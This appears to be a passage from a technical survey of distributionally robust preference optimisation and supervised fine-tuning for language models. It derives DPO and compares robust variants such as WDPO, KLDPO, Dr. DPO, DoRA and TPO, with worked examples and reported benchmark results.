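Preference shift occurs when a language model's later users judge answers differently from the original judges. Most robust methods for handling it start from DPO and change how much each recorded comparison counts.

### From comparisons to a loss

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, an answer $y^+$ that a judge preferred and an answer $y^-$ that the judge rejected. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two rewards sets the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

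$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the comparisons. It then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

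where $\beta$ is the price of departing from the reference policy. For any one prompt, this objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, with

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1. The solution picks the better answer with probability 0.73 at $\beta=1$ and 0.99995 at $\beta=0.1$.

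DPO solves this formula for the reward. The result is the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, multiplied by $\beta$, plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss on one comparison is then

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

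Training raises the margin $m$ without using a reward model or sampling new answers. It starts from $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where every margin is 0 and every loss is about 0.69.

DPO can favour the majority's answer much more strongly than the judges do. If 70% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.7$, which matches the split. But with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the trained model produces A about 4,800 times as often as B. If most users prefer B after release, nearly all of them will still get A.

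### One adversary for prompts, answers and labels

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to this loss. It treats the prompt, the two answers and the label as a single random draw, and lets the adversary pick any joint distribution within a radius of the training distribution. Its Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) measures the radius by Wasserstein distance, and Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) measures it by KL divergence.

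Solving either problem exactly would be too expensive for a language model, so they use the two standard approximations. WDPO adds a gradient penalty to the average loss, and KLDPO gives each comparison an exponential weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{WDPO}}=\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho_o\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2},\qquad w_i^{\text{KLDPO}}\propto e^{(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau}.$$

Here $\nabla_z$ is the gradient with respect to the data, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\tau$ is a temperature. Text is discrete, so the gradient has to be taken with respect to a continuous representation of it, such as the model's token vectors.

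Neither approximation fits preference shift very well. KLDPO can only reweight recorded comparisons, so if each pair of answers has one label, it cannot represent someone judging that pair the other way. It can therefore protect against a change of judges only to the extent that the existing judges disagreed. The result behind WDPO's penalty assumes a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. This is suitable for sampling error but not for a change of users, because collecting more comparisons from the original users does not make that change smaller.

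Xu and colleagues also prove how fast the learned parameters $\theta$ approach the best robust ones. The proof covers log-linear policies, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$ for fixed features $\psi$ of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most $B$. It also needs a coverage condition. Under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the features of the two answers must differ in every direction, with an average squared difference of at least $\lambda$. For WDPO, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

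$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{robust}}\|^2\le\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\kappa^2\lambda^2 n}},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2},\quad K=\log(1+e^{4\beta B}).$$

The distance itself therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. KLDPO has the same rate, but its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could match ordinary DPO's rate. The constants are also large enough that, with $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the WDPO bound improves on the trivial limit of $2B$ only after about 27 million comparisons. Both methods estimate the best parameters for the chosen ambiguity set, which suit future users only if the set covers their preferences.

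### Tests with reward models as judges

The paper motivates its methods with differences between regions, demographic groups and social trends, but its experiments use no human groups. Reward models supply the preferences, and the shift is between two scoring rules or between a scoring rule and a set of benchmarks.

In the smallest experiment, a classifier scored GPT-2's text for emotions. The training labels came from a mixture of 10% anger and 90% fear, and the evaluation moved gradually towards anger. DPO's score fell sharply as the evaluation moved away from the training mixture, while WDPO's and KLDPO's stayed roughly level. A second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with labels based on two qualities at a time, and evaluated it on five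 ArmoRM scores, at least three of which were not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO both beat DPO on all five scores in each of three settings.

In the largest experiment, the model generated ten answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, and the answers that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The evaluation used the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table shows the three tasks with the largest changes: instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MUSR).

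| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA 1B, WDPO ($\rho_o=0.01$) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| LLaMA 3B, WDPO ($\rho_o=0.005$) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
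| LLaMA 8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO improved considerably on DPO for the two larger models, but the DPO baseline may have been weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same LLaMA models with plain DPO on other data labelled by ArmoRM. Their 3B model scored 61.5% on IFEval and 21.4% on the harder MATH problems, and their 8B model scored 75.4% and 19.5%. The 8B results are close to KLDPO's, though the comparison is only rough because the training data and the number of passes differed. These benchmarks also have right answers, so they are a better measure of whether preference training damaged a model's skills than of whether the model would please new users.

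The temperatures are surprisingly low. At $\tau=0.005$, raising a comparison's loss by 0.1 multiplies its weight by nearly 500 million. If the code applies the formula as published, training soon depends almost entirely on the highest-loss comparison in each batch.

### Worst-case weights inside a batch

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a total variation ball. They aim mainly at prompts that differ from the training prompts, although for DPO the ball surrounds whole comparisons. For each batch of $n$ comparisons, a solver finds the weights

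$$q^*=\arg\max_q\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac12\sum_i\Big|q_i-\frac1n\Big|\le\rho,\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\quad q_i\ge0.$$

In a batch of ten with $\rho=0.2$, the comparison with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.3, the two with the lowest losses get 0 and the other seven keep 0.1. At $\rho=1$, the comparison with the highest loss gets all the weight. The worst case is less severe in a small batch than in the full dataset, and Mandal and colleagues bound this bias by a term of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. With log-linear policies, their robust DPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, using batches of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

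They trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback and measured how often it ranked the preferred answer first, both on that source and on two others:

| Robust DPO | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| $\rho=0.2$ | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| $\rho=0.4$ | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| $\rho=0.8$ | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
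| $\rho=1$ | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Robust training did not reduce performance on unshifted data here. The largest gain in the table is on the training source, which suggests that the method helped for some reason other than protection against shift. Perhaps ordinary DPO had not yet learned the difficult comparisons.

A radius that suits DPO can make a reward model trained the same way on the same comparisons much less accurate. On the RewardBench tests, the reward models' average accuracy rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at $\rho=0.2$, which is within the error bars, and then fell to 61.0% at $\rho=0.4$ and 46.4% at $\rho=1$. The reasoning tasks gained 4.6 points at $\rho=0.2$, while the difficult chat tasks lost 2.5. When Mandal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the robust reward models, accuracy on the training source changed by at most half a point at any radius. The best result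 on shifted data, at $\rho=0.1$, was a gain of 1.2 points on HHH Alignment and 1.7 on MT Bench.

### Groups with names

If developers know which group each judge belongs to, they can apply group DRO. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathbb E_{D_g}[\ell],$$

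where $D_g$ contains the comparisons of group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ add up to 1. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. The method's acronym, GRPO, more often refers to Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, multiplies the weight of its group by $\exp(\eta N\ell/N_g)$ and rescales all the weights to sum to 1, where $\ell$ is the loss on that comparison, $N_g$ is the number of comparisons in the group, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $\eta$ is a step size. A group whose losses stay high gains weight throughout training, and dividing by $N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often. For convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps.

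The method also includes the group's name or description in the prompt. When groups want opposite answers, this matters more than the weights, because it lets the model answer each group differently instead of giving everyone the same compromise. However, someone has to state or guess the user's group at deployment.

The main experiment used differences in opinion between people in different countries, unlike the tests with ArmoRM. The GlobalOpinionQA dataset records how survey respondents in different countries answered 2,554 questions on topics such as politics, religion and technology. Ramesh and colleagues used answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. They trained Gemma-2B with identity preference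 optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with the squared distance between the log-ratio difference $m/\beta$ and a fixed target. This stops the margin from growing without limit when all the labels agree.

Over five seeds, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between countries than ordinary IPO. It put extra weight on the second and fifth groups, on which the model had done worst before preference training. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Both had more data than India or China, so a shortage of data would not explain why the model did badly on them.

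This evidence is more about fairness between known groups than about changing preferences, because the same five countries appear in training and testing. Taking each country's most popular option also discards minority preferences within that country. Ramesh and colleagues expect no significant advantage from their method when groups are equally large and equally difficult. They also acknowledge that the worst-case objective can lower average performance, and offer a version with a parameter that balances worst-case and average performance.

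### Discounting comparisons that look wrong

Judges make mistakes, and the weights of KLDPO rise with the loss on a mistaken label. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a method with the opposite weights, called Dr. DPO:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\Big),\qquad w_i\propto e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}.$$

For two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, setting $\beta'=0.1$ puts almost all the weight on the comparison with the lower loss, whereas KLDPO at the same temperature would put almost all of it on the one with the higher loss.

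Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimising for the worst case within a KL ball, but their formula maximises the log-likelihood over the ball, so it picks the most favourable distribution. This makes Dr. DPO similar to the weights that Hussein and colleagues use to discard bad demonstrations. Its theoretical guarantee also fails if read as covering every distribution in the ball. The ball always contains the training distribution, but in the example the average loss on the training data is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

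The method works as a filter for noise. In their main test, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with some of the labels reversed at random. With 40% reversed, accuracy on clean test comparisons was 55.2% for DPO and 58.8% for Dr. DPO. When GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, the model won 49.0% of the time with DPO and 61.7% with Dr. DPO. With no added noise, Dr. DPO was still more accurate (66.2% against 63.6%), perhaps because the original dataset already contains wrong labels.

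Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, combine filtering with a real worst case. They study datasets that mix answers people preferred with answers that language models wrote. Their method, DoRA, trains a small classifier to recognise the preferred kind and turns its output $c$ into a calibration factor $\tilde h$ by way of the ratio $c/(1-c)$, with an upper limit. Pandian and Baheri used the same ratio to weight robot demonstrations. DoRA then applies a KL ball to the scaled losses:

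$$\min_\pi\ \lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\tilde h_i\ell_i/\lambda}\Big),$$

so a comparison's gradient has a weight proportional to $\tilde h_i e^{\tilde h_i\ell_i/\lambda}$. Take a suspicious record with a loss of 3 and $\tilde h=0.2$, and a trusted one with a loss of 1 and $\tilde h=1.2$. At $\lambda=1$, ordinary KL weights favour the suspicious record about sevenfold, while DoRA favours the trusted one about elevenfold.

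The ablation is the most useful part of the paper. When Mistral-7B was trained with LIRE, a method that learns from a list of answers, GPT-4o preferred its responses to the dataset's own on 72.8% of the dialogue prompts. Adding the KL worst case alone lowered this to 65.0%, while calibration alone raised it to 80.8% and the two together, as in DoRA, raised it to 84.0%. The results were less favourable in summarisation, where unmodified LIRE scored 82.5%, the worst case alone 70.0% and DoRA 81.0%. With a listwise version of DPO, none of these additions changed the dialogue score by more than about 3 points.

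On the original pairs, without added synthetic answers, DoRA raised ordinary DPO's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral-7B and from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama-8B. On UltraFeedback, it slightly lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score of listwise DPO, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the preferred answers in that dataset come from too many sources for the classifier to learn what they share. If preferences change, the classifier will also keep giving more weight to answers that resemble those the original judges preferred.

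### Separate limits for groups, prompts and labels

A user who sets one radius for the whole comparison cannot allow more change in the labels than in the prompts. Jian and Yang divide the ambiguity set into three parts, each with its own radius. The shares of the groups may move within a total variation ball. Within each group, prompts may move within a Wasserstein ball, and each label may flip with probability at most $\rho_S$. The pairs of answers stay fixed. Their method, TPO, minimises the worst case over all three parts.

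The label part has a simple solution. When the margin is positive, the adversary flips the label as often as it can, and the loss on one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho_S\max(m,0).$$

For $0<\rho_S<\tfrac12$ this loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho_S}{\rho_S}$. With $\rho_S=0.05$, the best margin is 2.94, where the model predicts its judge's choice with 95% confidence. Ordinary DPO would keep raising the margin. Of the methods with an ambiguity set over the data, this one most directly represents a judge who changes their mind about a recorded pair. But for positive margins it has the same loss as conservative DPO, an earlier variant that assumes a fixed share of wrong labels. In tests by Wu and colleagues, conservative DPO scored within 0.2 points of ordinary DPO, both with no labels flipped and with 40% flipped.

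TPO shifts the vectors that represent the prompts in the direction that raises the loss, up to a fixed distance, and keeps the preferred answer the same. As in the example of the car near the kerb, this assumes that nearby inputs call for the same response. TPO then multiplies each group's weight by a factor exponential in that group's robust loss, and projects the weights to keep them inside their ball. For log-linear policies, the parameter error shrinks as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group.

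Jian and Yang again used emotion scores as preferences. A clustering algorithm formed the six groups, synonyms replaced words in the prompts, and the labels moved from one scoring rule to another. The table gives the percentage of correctly ranked pairs for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Method | Unshifted, average | Unshifted, worst group | All three shifts, average | All three shifts, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
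| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.8 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Full TPO does best in all four columns and does not reduce performance on unshifted data. Most of its advantage under shift comes from the prompt component. Even when only the preferences changed, the prompt component alone scored 85.0%, compared with 83.3% for the label component alone. The groups-only version is equivalent to Group Robust Preference Optimization and did slightly worse than DPO on average in this table.

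The other robust methods did worse with LLaMA-3.2-1B. On unshifted data, DPO averaged 88.8%, WDPO 87.5% and Dr. DPO 84.2%. Under all three shifts, where robustness should help, DPO still led with 87.4%, compared with 86.7% for WDPO and 85.5% for Dr. DPO. So the gains that the original papers reported for WDPO and Dr. DPO do not carry over reliably to another setup, though Jian and Yang had less reason to tune competing methods than their own. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, TPO raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 75.4% to 79.6%, while most other scores changed by about a point or less.

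### Minority views and careless clicks

Return to the question on which 70% of judges prefer A and 30% prefer B. A model that is free to choose any margin would end up as follows, again with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability:

| Training objective | Predicted preference for A | Times the model gives A for each B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | towards 100% | no limit |
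| DPO | 70% | about 4,800 |
| TPO's label penalty, $\rho_S=0.05$ | 66.5% | about 950 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 60% | 69 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=0.1$ | 52% | 2.2 |
| Total variation ball, $\rho\ge0.2$ | 50% | 1 |

Worst-case training helps the 30% minority here only by undoing what the model learned from the comparisons. At a predicted preference of 50%, the model returns to its reference policy. If that policy gave B once in a hundred answers, the minority would still get B only that often. Dr. DPO, at its default setting, treats the minority's preferences as noise and increases the margin without limit.

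These numbers don't depend on why the judges disagreed, but the choice of method should. If the 30% were careless clicks, Dr. DPO would be the better choice, because KLDPO would throw away much correct information to accommodate them. If they were the views of a religious or regional minority, Dr. DPO would erase those views. Ramesh and colleagues' method can serve both sides in full, but only because its data identify who gave each judgement. An easier way to tell the two cases apart would be to ask the same people twice, since someone with an unusual preference should repeat their answer and someone who misclicked usually won't.

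### Pessimism about rewards

All of these methods still evaluate the policy only on the answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.495 each and a third answer, C, 0.01. Judges compared A with B and preferred A. One trained policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. Another gives them 0.094, 0.005 and 0.901, so it mostly produces C, which nobody has judged. Both policies make A 18.8 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss however the comparisons are weighted.

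χPO, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this problem. Xu and colleagues describe it as pessimism in the face of uncertainty: it penalises the policy's departure from the reference with a $\chi^2$-divergence, to stop training from exploiting errors in the estimated reward. The $\chi^2$-divergence has appeared before as a limit on how far an adversary may shift the data. In χPO it limits the policy, and there is no adversary over data.

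The choice of divergence matters in this example. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.49 for the first policy and 3.9 for the second, about 8 times as much. The $\chi^2$-divergence rises from 0.80 to 80, or 100 times as much, because it squares the ratio by which C became more likely. With a $\chi^2$ penalty, the reward estimate for C would have to be far higher to justify the second policy.

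The penalty also changes the loss on each comparison. Repeating the DPO derivation with a pure $\chi^2$ penalty replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio with the ratio itself, as long as both answers have nonzero probability. The margin is then about $1.8\beta$ for the first policy and $0.18\beta$ for the second. The loss is therefore lower for the first, even though C does not appear in the dataset.

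This kind of pessimism protects against rewards that the data doesn't determine, assuming the judges stay the same. It offers little protection when new users dislike the familiar answers, because it keeps the model close to them.

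## Supervised fine-tuning of language models as imitation

The reference policy in DPO and χPO usually comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT is behavioural cloning in an unusually simple environment, so there is very little for robust methods designed for robots to correct.

### Text as a sequence of actions

In the terms of Rohatgi and colleagues, the state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The SFT loss on one answer is

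$$L_\pi(x,y)=-\sum_{t}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

which is the log loss of BC added up over a trip.

Dynamics shift cannot occur inside an answer because each token is always added to the end of the text, unlike a steering command, which has different effects on ice and on dry road. It can occur only after the model finishes its turn, when a user or tool replies and the next state includes that reply. For example, users may become less patient after release, or a search tool may start returning errors.

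Each state also contains its whole history, so only one sequence of tokens leads to a given partial answer. In driving, by contrast, a car can reach the same bend from several roads.

### Why the flow constraint leaves nothing to choose

BE-DROIL and DrilDICE let an adversary reweight recorded steps in any way that satisfies the flow constraint. For single-turn answers with a fixed distribution $\mu$ of prompts, BE-DROIL's flow constraint determines every weight. Neither method's paper covers text, so this is a deduction from their equations and not a published result.

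No token leads to a bare prompt, so all visits to a prompt come from trips that start there. All visits to a longer state come from the state one token shorter. Following the constraint forward from the prompt gives

$$d(x,y_1,\dots,y_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,\mu(x)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The right side contains only the discount, the prompt distribution and the expert's policy, and BE-DROIL fixes all three. Changing the transitions cannot produce a different distribution either, because every recorded transition appends the chosen token. The only permitted distribution is therefore the expert's own, so the worst case equals the ordinary expected loss and BE-DROIL reduces to BC, however large the radius is.

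Suppose the data contain two equally common prompts with one three-token answer each. Prompt A asks for the capital of France, and the answer is "It is Paris". Prompt B asks for the capital of Australia, and the answer is "It is Canberra", but the model still tends to write "Sydney". With $\gamma=0.99$, the weights relative to the first token of each answer are:

| Token | Loss | Weight if trips start at prompts | Weight if trips start at any state |
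|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: It | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| A: is | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| A: Paris | 0.3 | 0.98 | 2.97 |
| B: It | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B: is | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| B: Canberra | 2.4 | 0.98 | 2.97 |

An unrestricted adversary would put all the weight on "Canberra", for a loss of 2.4. The flow constraint prevents this, because more weight on "Canberra" requires more on the tokens before it, "It" and "is", and on prompt B, whose share is fixed at one half. The average loss is therefore 0.55, the same as for BC. The discount makes the weights fall slightly along each answer. At $\gamma=0.99$ the 500th token would count for less than 1% of the first, so an implementation for text would need a $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

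DrilDICE's constraint fixes the total visits to each state but not how those visits are split among the actions recorded there. With one demonstration per prompt, each state has only one recorded action, so DrilDICE also reduces to BC. If prompt B had a second demonstration, "Canberra is the capital", the adversary could move weight between B's two answers, but not between prompts A and B. DrilDICE's theory assumes a deterministic expert, who would not give two answers to the same prompt.

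Unlike the equations, the implementations by Seo and colleagues (in their tests on simulated bodies) and by Agrawal and colleagues treat every recorded state as a possible start. On text, this loosens the link between a token and its prompt, because a trajectory can begin in the middle of an answer. The constraint still has only one solution, but it is no longer BC. Visits accumulate along the answer, so the third token gets almost three times the weight of the first, and the average loss in the example rises to 0.74. If B's difficult token came first instead of last, the same weights would give an average of 0.38. The weights do not protect against a worst case, because they depend on a token's position, not its loss.

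In practice, a neural network enforces the flow constraint only approximately, which gives the adversary some freedom. If either method beat SFT on single-turn answers, the reason would have to be this approximation or the position weights. DR-BC has no flow constraint and could put extra weight directly on "Canberra". However, in its theory, the radius is proportional to how much the transitions can change, so it is zero for appended tokens.

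### What can still vary

In single-turn text, robustness has to come from the prompts. If their distribution may vary within a set $\mathcal U$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[L_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

This is ordinary DRO over whole examples. The adversary picks a weight for each prompt, and that weight applies to every token of the answer. In the example, a total variation radius of 0.2 lets the adversary raise B's share from 50% to 70%. Each of B's tokens then has weight 1.4 and each of A's has weight 0.6, which raises the average loss per token to 0.69. The robust versions of DPO by Mandal and colleagues and by Jian and Yang allow prompts to vary at the preference stage.

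By the same reasoning, putting extra weight on the difficult parts of a single answer does not correspond to any change in prompts. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) use such weights in reinforcement learning, with f-divergence sets over spans of text, in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*. They report gains over the same token-level method without the sets: 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. These gains seem more likely to come from better training on difficult steps than from coverage of a shift in prompts.

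In conversations with tools, the tools' replies can also vary. Suppose that 5% of recorded tool calls return an error and BE-DROIL's adversary raises this to 20%. The expert's text then gets a weight of 4 after an error, 0.84 after a successful call, and 1 before the call. Training therefore emphasises recovery from errors, as it did recovery from skids in the driving example.

Two real conversations almost never share exactly the same text up to the tool call. Each recorded history has a single reply, which reweighting cannot replace with another. To use BE-DROIL here, developers would first have to sort replies into kinds, such as errors and successes, and treat similar histories as one state. This would be close to group DRO with kinds of reply as the groups. BE-DROIL's experiments covered only simulated robots, so this use remains a proposal.

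### Worst-case training on topics and sources

Researchers first applied DRO to language models trained on general text corpora. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) began with CVaR over individual sentences and found it too conservative, because it can favour invalid sentences over valid ones. Suppose 99% of a corpus consists of copies of one valid sentence and 1% consists of copies of one garbled sentence. Ordinary training gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Minimizing CVaR over the worst 1% gives each a probability of 0.5, so the model would write garbled text half the time. The paper's alternative, topic CVaR, lets the adversary reweight only whole topics, so garbled sentences spread evenly across topics cannot gain weight.

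*DoReMi* (2023) looks for the best proportions of sources, or domains, in the training data. It uses the same worst-case excess loss as Re-Mix, with text domains in place of robot datasets. The search runs on small models, but the resulting proportions worked for models 30 times larger and made training on the Pile, a public text collection, 2.6 times faster. As with Re-Mix, the worst-case bound does not apply to the final model.

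The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this criterion considers only the training domains, not validation data. A mixture that suits every domain may still be wrong for the tasks that developers care about. *GRAPE* (2025) therefore applies group DRO to the target tasks, giving more weight to those that improve most slowly and adjusting the domain weights to match. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) shows that noisy losses can also make the domain weights oscillate when a model sees each document only once. The search may then have to go through much of the collection before the weights settle.

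Fine-tuning has the same difficulty with smaller datasets. If a batch of 16 examples contains only one from a group, that example alone determines the estimate of the group's loss. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which fine-tunes models to produce structured outputs, identifies such estimates as a cause of unstable training. It also identifies a problem with group weights that must sum to one. With two groups, raising the harder group's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the easier group's to 0.2, so training may neglect the easier group. *STaR-DRO* addresses these problems with a sparser weighting rule that takes earlier losses into account.

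Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, study the case where each batch provides losses only for the sources it contains. Older measurements go out of date as the model changes, but measuring every source again would take a lot of computation. Their sampler keeps a moving average of each source's loss, with a margin of uncertainty that depends on how much recent data there is for that source. For example, one source might have an estimated loss of 0.50 with a margin of 0.05, while another that has not been sampled recently has 0.45 with a margin of 0.20. The second source's loss could be as high as 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the first, so it is worth sampling again. They report better worst-group results in SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, with negligible overhead.

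Two more methods apply DRO to other kinds of hard cases. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the adversarial inputs that cause the highest losses. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty. None of these methods comes with a proof that a deep network will do well on the worst group. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) proves such a guarantee even with arbitrarily wrong labels, but only for a single neuron.

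### Why longer answers can go wrong

Reweighting prompts does not address the errors that a model makes as it writes. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that these errors can grow with the length of the answer when the model class does not contain the expert, and the reason is fairly simple. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the class contains only two policies. Policy 1 copies the expert on 99% of prompts, but gives each correct token a probability of only 0.5 on the other 1%. Policy 2 gives the correct first token a probability of 0.5 on every prompt and copies the expert after that. Policy 1 gets about 1% of answers wrong, and policy 2 gets half of them wrong.

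Policy 2 has a log loss of 0.69 at any length. Policy 1 has an average log loss of $0.01\times0.69\times T$ for answers of $T$ tokens, which is 0.35 at 50 tokens and 6.9 at 1,000. SFT therefore selects policy 2 when answers are longer than 100 tokens. The log loss penalizes policy 1 at every further token of an answer that is already wrong, even though that answer is a single error.

Worst-case training over prompts (DRO) makes this mistake at shorter lengths than SFT does. At 50 tokens, an adversary with a KL radius of about 0.04 can raise the share of difficult prompts from 1% to 5%. Policy 1's loss then rises to 1.7 while policy 2's stays at 0.69, so DRO selects policy 2, whereas SFT would still select policy 1.

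Rohatgi and colleagues also limit how bad the result can be. Suppose that the expert never gives a token more than $W$ times the probability that a policy in the class gives it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a constant factor, the squared Hellinger distance between SFT's policy and the expert is then at most

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)+\log W\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{T\log W}{\delta}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(\pi,\pi^*).$$

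The first term shrinks as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows. The second does not, and for $T=1{,}000$, $W=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.1$ it multiplies the best available policy's error by about 69,000. Two modifications reduce this factor:

- Developers can train several policies on separate parts of the data and use the remaining data to choose between them. This removes the division by $\delta$, which brings the factor down to about 6,900. For $\delta=0.1$ it takes three policies.
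- If they know the probabilities that the expert gave to its tokens, they can mix these with the model's own probabilities inside the logarithm. A factor of $\log(Tn)$ then replaces $\log W$, which helps when the model gives some of the expert's tokens almost no probability.

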